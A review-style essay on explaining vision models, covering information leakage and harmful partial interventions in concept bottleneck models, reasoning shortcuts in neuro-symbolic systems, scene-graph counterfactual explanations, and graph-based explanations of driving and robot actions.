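Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model without leakage then loses accuracy because it can use only the listed concepts. Its explanations are no more complete than a leaky model's, because both use the same list.

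Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. "Sufficiency" requires the extra information to include everything relevant to the label that the concepts omit. "Localisation" requires information about each concept to stay in the part of the representation that changes when a user corrects that concept. To encourage this, training adds a loss that measures how well the model predicts the label after a program sets all concepts to their true values.

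The main test used photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 concepts. The leaky model had 500 additional unnamed numbers that its head could use freely. It identified the species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model with independent training. The two were almost equally good at recognising the concepts, with an average area under the ROC curve of 93.7% and 93.9%. The leaky model also benefited more from corrections.

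Espinosa Zarlenga then compared which five inputs had the largest weights for each species in different models. The leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45. A leaky model trained without the additional loss shared 2.01 with the non-leaky one.

This shows that the leaky model gives the named concepts much the same importance relative to each other. It doesn't show how much they matter in total, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that the unnamed numbers determine many of the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that a partial explanation can still be useful, but readers need to know that it is partial, and they can't learn this from a list of concept scores.

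### Partial corrections that do harm

The additional loss trains the model for the case in which someone has corrected every concept, but users are more likely to correct only two or three. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied this second case in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a correction from within the same line of work.

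The paper proves that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, don't make corrections safe. Correcting a concept can increase the average error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

This can happen when the unnamed numbers compensate for a mistake in a concept. Suppose a model estimates the number of vehicles in a street by adding a "bicycle" concept to an unnamed number. It misses a bicycle, so the concept contributes 0, but the model has learned to make up for such misses through the unnamed number, which contributes 1. The total of 1 is correct. If a user corrects "bicycle" to 1, the unnamed number stays at 1 and the total becomes 2.

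Verghese and colleagues tested this on the same bird dataset with 80 lists of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and checked whether the average task loss ever rose above its level before any correction. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the task loss by 0.0198 on average. With Espinosa Zarlenga's additional training loss, correcting them all reduced the task loss by 0.0019, but it still rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2% of the orders.

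To fix this, they add a loss that penalises the model during training whenever correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse. It reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%, but the concept scores were slightly less accurate than with standard training, with a mean squared error of 0.146 instead of 0.141.

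Corrections did more harm when the list of concepts left out more of the relevant information. This weakens the case for benign leakage, since incomplete lists are the reason for allowing leakage. However, the remaining increases are small, and an order of corrections counts as harmful even if the average loss rises only slightly. The orders were also random, whereas a user would probably start with the most obvious mistakes.

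### Two symbols that can trade places

Rounding the scores removes most leakage, but it doesn't help if a symbol has the wrong meaning. This can happen in neuro-symbolic models, where a network extracts concepts from an image and fixed logical rules derive the decision from them. The training data usually has labels only for the decisions, because annotating every concept is expensive.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of reasoning shortcuts, use the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Suppose a network has learned to output "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights:

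| In the street | Correct decision | Network's symbols after the swap | Decision from those symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | neither | go |
| red light only | stop | pedestrian only | stop |
| pedestrian only | stop | red light only | stop |
| both | stop | both | stop |

The table's four rows cover every possible case, and the decisions match in all of them. More photographs with correct decisions would only repeat these rows, so they could not reveal the swap.

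Other shortcuts come from gaps in the data. In a task from the survey, a model has to add two handwritten digits. If the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the model can classify 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get 9. Including the right sums in the training data would rule this out.

The survey defines reasoning shortcuts formally. Let g be the list of true concepts in an image, α(g) the list that the network outputs, and β the rule that turns a list into a decision. The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity, the network is able to learn it, and

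β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g that occurs in the data. This version assumes that the network gives definite answers. The survey also covers networks that output probabilities.

If M combinations lead to the same decision, there are Mᴹ ways to map them onto each other without changing the decision. In the street example, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", which gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 mappings. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts, including the swap and a mapping that outputs "red light" whenever there is any reason to stop.

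A car that only has to follow this rule will behave correctly with any of these shortcuts, but its explanations will be wrong. If the model with the swap stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would give a red light as the reason. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with other rules. The survey gives the example of an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. With the symbols swapped, it would drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

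A person who compares the symbols with a few photographs will soon notice the swap caused by a reasoning shortcut, but the same check never reveals the leakage in the bicycle score.

### Symmetries in the rules

The swap is possible because the rule is symmetric in its two conditions. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use such symmetries in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* to check a set of rules before any training. They assume that each of the network's outputs has one fixed meaning and ask how many ways of assigning names to outputs satisfy all the rules. If there is only one, the rules allow no shortcuts of this kind.

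A quick check is to swap two names and see whether the rules still hold. Rules that still hold, as the stop rule does, fail the check. Takemura and colleagues prove that such rules always allow a shortcut if each name belongs to exactly one output.

A network can pass the check and still mislabel what it sees. Suppose a network labels the colours of traffic lights that change from red to green to amber and back to red, and the only rule is that the labels must follow this order. Swapping any two labels breaks the rule. But the network can call red "green", green "amber" and amber "red", and the order will still be right. There are two such rotations, so the rule allows two shortcuts that the check does not detect. Takemura and colleagues give the same argument with the numbers 0, 1 and 2.

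They therefore used a logic solver to search for every valid assignment of names, and applied it to eight benchmark tasks, including two about driving. In the table, "names shared" means that several outputs may have the same name. The last column shows, for the case where names could be shared, how many outputs a simple repair program had to tie to their correct names to remove all shortcuts.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, names shared | Shortcuts, names not shared | Outputs fixed by the repair |
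|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (digits) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (digits) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (digits) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | repair failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | repair failed |

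Arithmetic rules are strict enough to determine most of the names, but the driving rules are much weaker. In BDD-OIA, the program had to fix all 21 outputs, so a developer might as well have specified the meaning of every symbol from the start.

The solver stopped counting at 10,000, and for the last four tasks it used only two to eight artificial examples. The full training data might rule out many of the shortcuts. The two failed repairs are also puzzling. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on SDD-OIA to weak rules, but fixing all 21 outputs should always leave exactly one assignment, so the cause may lie in the experiment's setup.

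The analysis also covers fewer shortcuts than the survey's definition. For the stop rule, the swap is the only alternative it finds when names can't be shared. It doesn't cover a symbol whose meaning depends on the rest of the image, such as a "red light" output that responds to real red lights and to pedestrians when there is no light.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. Takemura and colleagues calculate how many labels are necessary. If there are r names and k shortcuts, a learner needs labels for at least log_r(k + 1) outputs, rounded up. It never needs more than the number of outputs on which the valid assignments differ. In the traffic-light example, r is 3 and k is 2, so one label is enough. Once a label identifies the output that means "red", the order determines the others.

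In another of their examples, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules require the first and last outputs to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight assignments of digits to outputs satisfy these rules. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two of them, and also fixing the first as 0 leaves only the correct one.

These figures are based on the assumption that a label fully determines an output's meaning. In practice, each label applies to one photograph, and a network may need many labelled photographs to recognise pedestrians in rain or at night.

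Another remedy is to train the same network on a second task with different rules. Suppose the training data also includes emergencies, in which the car should go unless there is a pedestrian. At a red light with no pedestrian, the car should stop in ordinary traffic but go in an emergency. It should always stop for a pedestrian. If the network recognises emergencies correctly, the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3. The remaining three concern only red lights in scenes with a pedestrian, where the light never affects the decision.

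Restricting what the network can learn helps too. Marconato and colleagues consider a task with two binary digits, in which the label indicates whether they differ. A network that processes both digits together has 15 possible shortcuts, even if the data contains every combination. If it has to process each digit separately and in the same way, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

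The survey also lists prototypes, which tie each concept to typical examples, and methods for detecting when a model's concepts are ambiguous. For example, the networks in an ensemble could learn different shortcuts, so that some label an object a pedestrian and others label it a red light, although all of them output "stop". Users could then see which symbols not to trust. According to the survey, finding an effective remedy that requires little annotation is still an open problem.

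### Which faults can occur in detector graphs

Most of these experiments used lists of concepts for a whole image, whereas a detector graph has a separate node for each object. How far the findings apply to such graphs depends on the training, and the following is mostly inference from how the systems learn.

A frozen detector trained on labelled boxes is very unlikely to swap "pedestrian" and "red light". Its training directly penalised confusing the two, and later training on the decision can't change its parameters. Using such a detector is the same remedy as labelling every concept. The detector can still make ordinary mistakes, but its training doesn't favour those that leave the decision unchanged.

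Freezing the detector gives less protection against leakage. Training a model on a frozen detector's scores corresponds to sequential training, and Parisini and colleagues note that earlier work found similar leakage in sequential and joint training. The scores can carry extra information even if nobody designed them to. A rider's legs cover part of the bicycle, which may lower the bicycle's score, and the experiments with replaced backgrounds showed that detection also depends on the surroundings. A GNN trained on the scores could learn to use such differences, and logits would give it more information about them than rounded labels would.

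Both faults are more likely if the detector continues to learn from the final decision. The question-answering system of Yang, Mao and colleagues learned this way, adjusting its object scores to make later steps succeed. Keeping the loss for labelled boxes during this phase should help preserve the meaning of object names, much as a high λ does in a concept bottleneck model. Relations and states, such as "waiting to cross", are more at risk because they often have few or no annotations.

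*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tests concept bottleneck models that learn from the output of vision-language models instead of human annotations. One of these models comes closer to detector graphs because it used the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO to label the training images and discard doubtful detections. Across three datasets, the automatic concept labels could differ considerably from experts' annotations, and the models often predicted the right final label from poor concepts. Accurate concepts were not reliably better in other respects, such as leakage. These results suggest that a detector's labels are an imperfect substitute for human ones, though the study concerns whole images and not the nodes of a graph.

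Developers could test a detector graph for leakage by taking photographs in which a bicycle is clearly visible and checking whether the bicycle's score predicts the presence of a rider. If it does, they could give a ridden bicycle the typical score of a parked one, leave the rest of the graph unchanged, and see whether the decision changes. Rounding all the scores is a weaker test, because it also removes legitimate information about how certain the detector was.

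## Counterfactual explanations made by editing scene graphs

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for a classifier to give another output. If a classifier labels a photograph "unsafe cycling", the explanation might be that the rider would have to wear a helmet. Graph-based methods usually arrive at such an explanation by comparing descriptions of existing photographs, without changing any of them, even though it sounds like a causal claim that adding a helmet would change the classifier's output.

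The smallest change that alters a classifier's output is often a pattern of pixels too faint to see, which explains nothing to a reader. *Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures the size of a change by how much it alters the meaning, so that turning a cat into a dog is a smaller change than turning it into an ant.

### From concept sets to full graphs

The method needs a collection of images with descriptions in a knowledge base. The classifier labels every image. To explain an image's label, the program searches the images with the desired label for the one whose description takes the least editing to reach from the first image's. The explanation is that second image and the list of edits.

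The cost of replacing one concept with another is the number of steps between them in a hierarchy such as WordNet. In a hierarchy where cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals, replacing "cat" with "mammal" has a cost of 1, with "dog" 2, and with "ant" 4. The cost of inserting or deleting a concept is its distance from the top of the hierarchy. Users can assign an infinite cost to impossible edits, such as making an old person young.

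Comparing full graphs takes too long for large collections, so Dervakos and colleagues convert each graph into sets. Every object becomes a set containing its name and its outgoing relations. If a cat is eating a fish, the cat becomes {cat, eating fish} and the fish gets its own set.

This conversion loses information about which object is which. *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person sitting on a motorbike in a shop while another motorbike stands on the road outside. The sets record that the person is riding a motorbike, that one motorbike is in a shop and that one is on a road, but not which one the person is riding. The paper's method therefore keeps the whole graph.

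### A worked edit

The graph edit distance between two graphs G and H is the lowest total cost of any series of edits that turns G into H:

GED(G, H) = min Σ c(e)

where c(e) is the cost of edit e, and an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a node or an edge.

Suppose G describes a man on a bike and H describes a man on a bike who is wearing a helmet. In an invented hierarchy, a helmet is a kind of headgear, headgear is a kind of clothing, and clothing is a kind of object, which is the top category. The relation "wearing" is one step below the top of a separate hierarchy for relations.

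| Edit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Insert the node "helmet" | 3 |
| Insert the edge "wearing" from the man to the helmet | 1 |
| Graph edit distance | 4 |

If the rider in H were a woman, the program would also have to replace "man" with "woman". This would add another 2 to the total, because both words are one step below "person".

Suppose the man in the original photograph has hung his helmet on the handlebars. The program deletes the edge "on" between helmet and bike and inserts "wearing" between man and helmet, for a total of two edits. A method that lists only object names would find no difference, because both photographs contain a man, a bike and a helmet. Sets that include relations would capture the change, so full graphs are needed mainly for scenes with several similar objects, like the two motorbikes.

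### Finding the nearest image

Computing exact graph edit distance is NP-hard, and known exact methods can take exponential time. Dimitriou and colleagues reduce the work with a GNN. For a collection of 500 images, they first use a fast approximation to compute the edit distance for about 70,000 of the roughly 125,000 possible pairs. They then train the GNN to turn each graph into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that the squared distance between two embeddings is close to the edit distance between their graphs.

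To explain an image, the program ranks the other images by how similar their embeddings are to its embedding and takes the highest-ranked one with a different label. It then works out the list of edits for this pair only. If the images have known classes, the program searches the class that the classifier most often confuses with the original image's class. Otherwise, it accepts any other class.

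For a single collection, using the GNN saves a modest amount of time. Comparing every pair of bird graphs in their main experiment took 46,220 seconds, while training the GNN took 32,691. After that, each retrieval takes a fraction of a second. *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2024) also tests networks that learn embeddings without edit distances. These trained in under two minutes instead of about three hours, but on densely connected graphs the best of them found the image with the smallest edit distance only 10.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the supervised GNN.

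### Edits between birds

The main experiment explains a ResNet50 network that identifies bird species. The graphs come from human annotations of the photographs. In each graph, "has" edges connect a central node for the bird to its parts, and further edges connect the parts to their colours, shapes and patterns.

One competing method is the concept-set approach of Dervakos and colleagues. The other, *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022), is pixel-based. It replaces small regions of a bird image with matching regions from another species until the network's prediction changes. It makes these swaps in the network's internal feature maps, so it uses the network at every step.

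Dimitriou and colleagues counted the graph edits between each original photograph and the one each method retrieved. The last column shows how often the retrieved photograph was the one with the smallest edit distance from the original.

| Method | Node edits | Edge edits | Total edits | Nearest by edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graphs | 6.16 | 4.34 | 10.5 | 19% |
| Concept sets | 8.07 | 3.66 | 11.73 | 2% |
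| Swapped regions | 8.43 | 4.70 | 13.13 | 2% |

The graph method needs the fewest edits, but unlike the region-swapping method, it was trained to minimise a very similar quantity. It still fails to find the nearest photograph four times out of five, so its explanations describe a small change but usually not the smallest one.

The advantage nearly disappears on everyday scenes from Visual Genome. For densely connected graphs, the average was 12.11 edits with full graphs and 12.2 with concept sets. For randomly chosen graphs, the averages were 19.72 and 19.67, respectively. The two methods retrieved the same image in about three quarters of cases.

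Dimitriou and colleagues defend edit distance as the standard because it is deterministic, covers both objects and relations, and is already accepted in their field. These are good reasons to compare descriptions of images with it, but agreement with edit distance can't show why a classifier chose a label. There is also some doubt about edit distance as a standard for readers, because *U-CECE*, a later paper from the same group (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026), reports that people and vision-language models often preferred the GNN's explanations to those with the smallest exact edit distance.

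### What people learned from the explanations

Dimitriou and colleagues also tested whether people could learn from the explanations. The participants were 33 unpaid software engineering students aged 19 to 25 who knew nothing about bird species. They first looked at unlabelled photographs of two species, called A and B. They then studied pairs of training examples with coloured graphs that marked the edits from A to B. Finally, they sorted the original photographs into A and B without any graphs.

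Seventeen students saw both photographs and graphs in the learning phase, and the other 16 saw only graphs. Dimitriou and colleagues compared both groups' results with the published result for Vandenhende and colleagues' method.

| Learning material | Participants | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and graphs | 17 students | 93.88% |
| Graphs only | 16 students | 89.28% |
| Photographs with one region visible and the rest blurred | 25 crowd workers | 82.1% |

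Students who had only read about a species in a graph could then recognise it in photographs, which is impressive. But the comparison with the pixel-based method is weak. The 82.1% comes from other participants and a different network, VGG-16, and the crowd workers saw much less of each bird. Vandenhende and colleagues also selected image pairs that favoured their method. With random pairs, accuracy was 80.5%.

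The study had no group that learned without explanations. An earlier paper, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), compared learning with and without them. Nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with them. Part of any score in such a test therefore comes from guessing and from seeing labelled examples.

A more basic problem is that the test measures how well people learn to distinguish two species. Dimitriou and colleagues take the results as evidence that participants understood the classifier's reasoning, but participants could get the same scores by studying a good field guide, which would teach them nothing about the classifier. In a better test, participants would predict the classifier's answers on photographs that it gets wrong.

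Dimitriou and colleagues' reason for using only birds supports this objection. Suppose all the bedrooms in a collection had televisions and none of the kitchens did. The explanations would often include "add TV", and a network trained on such data might rely on televisions. But people already know what a bedroom looks like, so they would ignore the television and sort new photographs correctly. Dimitriou and colleagues conclude that the explanation would be of no value to people, yet it could be the most useful explanation, because it would show what the network had learned.

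### Same labels, same explanations

If F is the classifier and Gᵢ the graph of image i, the ideal version of the method chooses the image

j* = argmin GED(Gᵢ, Gⱼ), over all j with F(j) ≠ F(i)

The method uses the classifier only in the final condition, which compares labels. The graphs come from annotators or a separate scene-graph generator, and the weights for the edits come from WordNet. Two networks that agree on the label of every image in the collection must therefore receive the same explanations, however differently they work. The GNN doesn't change this, since it learns only from graphs and edit distances.

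In an invented example with four photographs, two networks decide whether cycling is safe. One checks for a helmet. The other has learned to use the brightness of the sky, because the photographs of helmeted riders in its training data were taken on sunny days.

| Photograph | Graph | Sky | Helmet network | Sky network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man on bike | grey | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2 | man on bike, wearing helmet | bright | safe | safe |
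| 3 | woman on bike | grey | unsafe | unsafe |
| 4 | woman on bike, wearing helmet | bright | safe | safe |

The nearest "safe" image to photograph 1 is photograph 2, at a distance of 4, while photograph 4 is at a distance of 6. The explanation for both networks is therefore "add a helmet and have the man wear it", which is right for the helmet network but wrong for the sky network.

Adding the sky to the graphs would not solve the problem, because both networks would then get the explanation "add a helmet and make the sky bright", and a reader couldn't tell which edit mattered. The queries of Liartis and colleagues have the same problem when two features always occur together. *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* presents leaving colour, contrast and brightness out of the graphs as an advantage, because they then can't mislead the search for similar scenes. But such graphs also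 can't show when a classifier relies on brightness.

One published experiment used labels whose criterion is known. Dervakos and colleagues collected 190 photographs of people riding bicycles or motorbikes and 69 of people beside parked ones, and sorted them by hand into "driver" and "pedestrian". Dimitriou and colleagues reused the photographs and describe the hand-sorting as a "non-neural classifier". The most common edits from "pedestrian" to "driver" included putting a man on a bike, which was the actual criterion, but also putting a helmet on a head. Helmets were not a criterion, but riders wear them more often. The method therefore identified differences between the two groups of photographs, only some of which were the reason for the labels.

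### The case for explaining black boxes

In one example from Dervakos and colleagues, replacing "forest" with "bedroom" turns the description of a wild animal into that of a domestic one. They write that they cannot know whether the edited image would get the new label, because they cannot edit the pixels and rerun the classifier. They suggest that a user who sees this explanation could try photographs of wild animals in bedrooms.

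Dervakos and colleagues defend the approach mainly on practical grounds. Companies often give users access to a model's answers but not its internals, so users can't apply methods that need the internals. Explanations in words are also easier to criticise. A statement that a dog's coat would have to be red shows which feature led to the label "labrador", whereas a heat map highlighting the dog's whole body doesn't. A reader can then check whether the collection contains too many red labradors. They also argue that mistakes in these explanations can come only from the data, which people can correct by choosing images and descriptions more carefully.

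The four photographs partly support this argument. Suppose someone adds a fifth, of a man in a helmet under a grey sky. The helmet network classifies it as safe and the sky network classifies it as unsafe, so their explanations now differ. For the sky network, the nearest "safe" image is photograph 2, whose graph is identical, so the explanation contains no edits. This is a clear sign that the graphs lack something the network uses. But people would be most likely to add this photograph if they already suspected that the network was using the sky.

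The method has also pointed to plausible faults in real classifiers. One classifier of places labelled a photograph of a bedroom with a child in it "playhouse", and the explanation for a similar bedroom was "add a child". Dervakos and colleagues also examined a network that detects COVID-19 from recordings of coughs. Changing the speaker from male to female was among the most common edits from "negative" to "positive". In the training data, they found that 42% of the women had tested positive, compared with 27% of the men. This difference made the possible bias more credible, but to confirm it they would still have had to change the apparent sex of a voice and run the network again.

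Dervakos and colleagues tested whether such patterns came from a peculiarity of their image collection by repeating the comparison between bedrooms and veterinarians' offices with images from Visual Genome instead of COCO. They found similar edits, which makes an odd selection of images a less likely cause. The test can't rule out correlations found in both collections, such as animals appearing with examination tables.

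### Editing the photograph as well

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) lists edits in much the same way as the earlier methods, but also carries them out on the photograph. A detector and a segmentation model locate the part to edit, and an image generator repaints it. The classifier runs again after every edit, until its label changes or the list is finished. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier methods, which they now criticise for assuming without evidence that classifiers use the same concepts as people.

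On Visual Genome, a ResNet18 network changed its label after about 2.5 edits on average. The earlier methods listed about 12 edits for the same network, so most of those were probably not needed to change the label.

When a DenseNet network classified driving photographs by whether the car should stop or move, 11% to 15% of attempts to change its label by editing the photograph failed. Dervakos and colleagues had called their explanations guaranteed to be valid because the edits always lead to the description of a real image with the desired label. That guarantee covers the real image but not an edited photograph that fits the same description.

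In one photograph, a car blocks the road. After only the car was removed, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model, changed their answer from "stop" to "move". DenseNet changed its answer only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building. On average, DenseNet needed 5.22 edits, while people thought the label should change after 2.21.

Spanos and colleagues take this as a sign that DenseNet doesn't use human concepts. That may be true, but the image generator complicates the comparison. People judged only about 60% of DenseNet's final images to be visually correct, and the network may have reacted to a strange halo or a smear instead of the missing building. Spanos and colleagues acknowledge this risk and that they had only a small group of human judges.

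If the label changes after an edit, that change to the pixels was enough to alter this network's answer for this photograph, which comparing graphs cannot establish. Painting a helmet onto the man in photograph 1 while leaving the sky grey would change the answer of the helmet network but not that of the sky network. To attribute the change to the helmet itself, a researcher would also need controls, such as painting a woollen hat in the same place or repainting the bare head. Restricting the edit to one region also helps, because changes elsewhere in the image then can't have caused the new label. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) restricts edits in this way to support causal conclusions.

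Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build the classifier into the image generator, so that users can switch named concepts on and off. The resulting images show what that classifier associates with a concept. To learn about a different network, someone would have to run that network on the images.

This method has rarely been used to test relations, although they are the main reason for using graphs instead of lists of objects. The system of Spanos and colleagues inserts, removes and replaces objects but ignores the edges between them. Testing the edge "wearing" would require two versions of the same photograph, one with the helmet on the rider's head and one with it on the handlebars.

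## Models that explain or decide from the graph

Comparing scene graphs shows how two photographs differ, but not why a classifier labeled them differently. A graph is tied more closely to a decision when a model takes it as input. Some systems train a second model to explain, from a graph, an action that a driver or robot has already taken. In others, the part that makes the decision receives no information about the scene except the graph. Vision-language models can also write out a graph before answering, but they still have the image, so they don't have to use the graph.

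### Explaining a driving action afterwards

Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations*, use a scene graph to explain why a vehicle stopped, turned or slowed down. Their Qualitative Explainable Graph has a node for every object and an edge between any two objects that appear together in at least one frame. For each frame, the edge records four rough relations instead of exact measurements:

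| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Distance | the pedestrian is "close" to the car |
| Trajectory | the car is approaching a pedestrian who is standing still |
| Relative position | the two boxes overlap from left to right but not from front to back |
| Direction | the pedestrian is to the north-west |

A program derives these relations from the objects' boxes. For distance relations, it compares the distance between the centres of two boxes with fixed thresholds.

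To explain an action, the system pairs the acting vehicle with every other object in the most recent frames. Each type of action has its own classifier, which scores how likely a pair's relations are to have caused that action. The system gives the highest-scoring pair as the explanation. In one example, a car stopped at an intersection in a car park, and the system picked out an approaching car as the cause. Building the graph took less than 50 milliseconds per frame, even with 160 objects.

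These classifiers score each pair separately, so they can't take the rest of the scene into account. The GNN in *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* processes the whole graph before it scores the pairs. On 2,465 graphs in which annotators had marked the relevant objects, it compared as follows with two models that score pairs separately:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
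|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 17.6% | 63.2% | 27.3% |
| AdaBoost | 9.4% | 74.7% | 16.8% |
| Random forest | 8.8% | 71.9% | 15.7% |

The GNN is clearly more precise, but more than four in five of the objects it selects were not marked by the annotators. Some of these may have mattered, because the training data has only one object marked as relevant per frame.

### Many good models, many explanations

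Two models can choose the same object for different reasons. Many different models can predict about equally well from the same data, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured how much such models differ in their explanations of driving actions.

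The researchers used 2,131 scenes and 12 possible actions, each a combination of a direction and a speed. They trained 100 boosted-tree models, which combine many small decision trees and score pairs of objects, and 116 GNNs, which receive the whole graph. They kept every model that performed within 5% of the best of its kind, which left all 100 tree models and 32 GNNs. For each scene, they used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its input features, to rank the 42 features of each tree model and the 45 of each GNN by their contribution to the prediction.

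Kendall's W measures how similar several rankings are, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Suppose three models rank three features:

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model C | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Trajectory | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Position | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

If all three models agreed, the sums would be 3, 6 and 9. If their preferences cancelled out, every sum would be 6. W measures how far apart the sums are:

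W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of models, n the number of features, and S the sum of the squared differences between each rank sum and the average. Here S is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so W is 96/216 = 0.44.

These were the average values across the driving scenes:

| Models | All predictions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 boosted-tree models | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 32 GNNs | 0.07 | 0.14 |

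If 32 models ranked the features at random, W would average 1/32, or 0.03, so the GNNs agreed only slightly more than chance.

The rise for correct predictions may be partly an artefact, because W tends to be higher with fewer models and only some of the GNNs were right about any given scene. Two random rankings have an average W of 0.5, and a single ranking always has a W of 1. Spieker and colleagues found a maximum of 1.00 among the correct GNN predictions and suggest that the networks sometimes agree perfectly. However, a scene that only one GNN got right would also give a W of 1.

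More reassuringly, they also report that the models largely agreed on the few most important features. They measured this with a version of Fleiss' kappa that assumes two models would agree about a feature half the time by chance. However, when each model names one top feature out of 42, any two models will agree that at least 40 of the features are not the top one. Models that chose their top feature at random would have a kappa of about 0.91, which would fall to about zero if they each chose 20 features. The high agreement on the top few features is therefore weak evidence, as is the decline in the GNNs' agreement when more features are counted.

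Some of the disagreement is probably harmless. The features describe the same objects over several frames, so one model may use the distance in the fourth frame and another the distance in the fifth, although the two distances are nearly always the same. Spieker and colleagues also point out that a scene can contain several good reasons to stop, such as a person on the crossing and a ball rolling into the street. They recommend looking for features that are important in many good models and treating disagreement between models as a sign of uncertainty.

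Even perfect agreement would not show why a particular car stopped. The models learn from graphs of the surroundings and recorded actions, with no data from inside the system that controls the car. Suppose two self-driving cars stop in front of the same pedestrian. One stops because it detected the pedestrian, while the other missed the pedestrian but stops for a line on its map. The graph and the action are the same for both cars, so each of the 100 models would give the same explanation for both stops. Counterfactuals retrieved by comparing graphs have the same limitation. The relevance labels don't show why a car stopped either, because they record what annotators thought was important for a driver's decision.

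### Helping people fix a robot's mistakes

An explanation from outside the system can still be useful, especially when the cause of a problem is visible in the scene. In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, Das and Chernova (2021) studied robots that fail to pick up an object. They adapted the Motifs network to predict spatial relations, such as a credit card being underneath a newspaper, and attributes, such as a vase being fragile. A second model ranked the relations by how well they explained the failure, and a template turned the top one into a sentence beginning "the robot could not pick up the credit card because...".

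They tested the explanations on 90 people with no expertise in robotics, in six groups of 15. Each person first looked at 16 failures without explanations and tried to identify causes and remedies, then did the same for 16 other failures. In this second round, one group again received no explanations, and another received explanations from an older system, which would describe the credit card only as "occluded". The other four groups received scene-graph explanations, either ranked or unranked, based on either the true relations or the network's predictions.

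Across all failure types, people who received ranked explanations improved significantly more at identifying causes than those who received unranked explanations, the older explanations, or no explanations. Unranked explanations listed every relation of the object, which often hid the one that mattered. When a failure had several causes, only ranked explanations based on the true relations led to significant improvement.

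This is good evidence that a short, relevant scene description helps people, but the conditions were favourable because the images came from a simulator and the network received the true boxes and object names. The study also doesn't test whether the explanations describe the robot's own software. The explanation system receives an image and the name of the object. If a planning bug had made the robot fail while a newspaper happened to cover the card, the system would probably still have given the newspaper as the cause.

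### A robot that acts on a selected subgraph

A system can rule out some of these mismatches by making decisions only from the graph. The robot controller in *SIR* (Mattes, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) does this for kitchen tasks such as closing a cabinet or turning on a tap.

The system first makes a graph with a node for every object and an edge between every pair. Each node holds the position of the object's bounding box and a list of numbers that a vision network computes from that part of the image. Another network scores the nodes according to the instruction, such as "close the door", and the system keeps only the highest-scoring ones. A GNN then condenses the remaining subgraph into one list of numbers, and the controller uses this list and the instruction to choose the robot's next ten movements.

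Mattes and colleagues compared this with a controller that receives ordinary image features and one that receives the full graph. These are the average success rates over 24 simulated tasks, with and without extra objects placed in the kitchen:

| Input | Normal kitchen | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| Full graph | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Selected subgraph | 19.5% | 19.2% |

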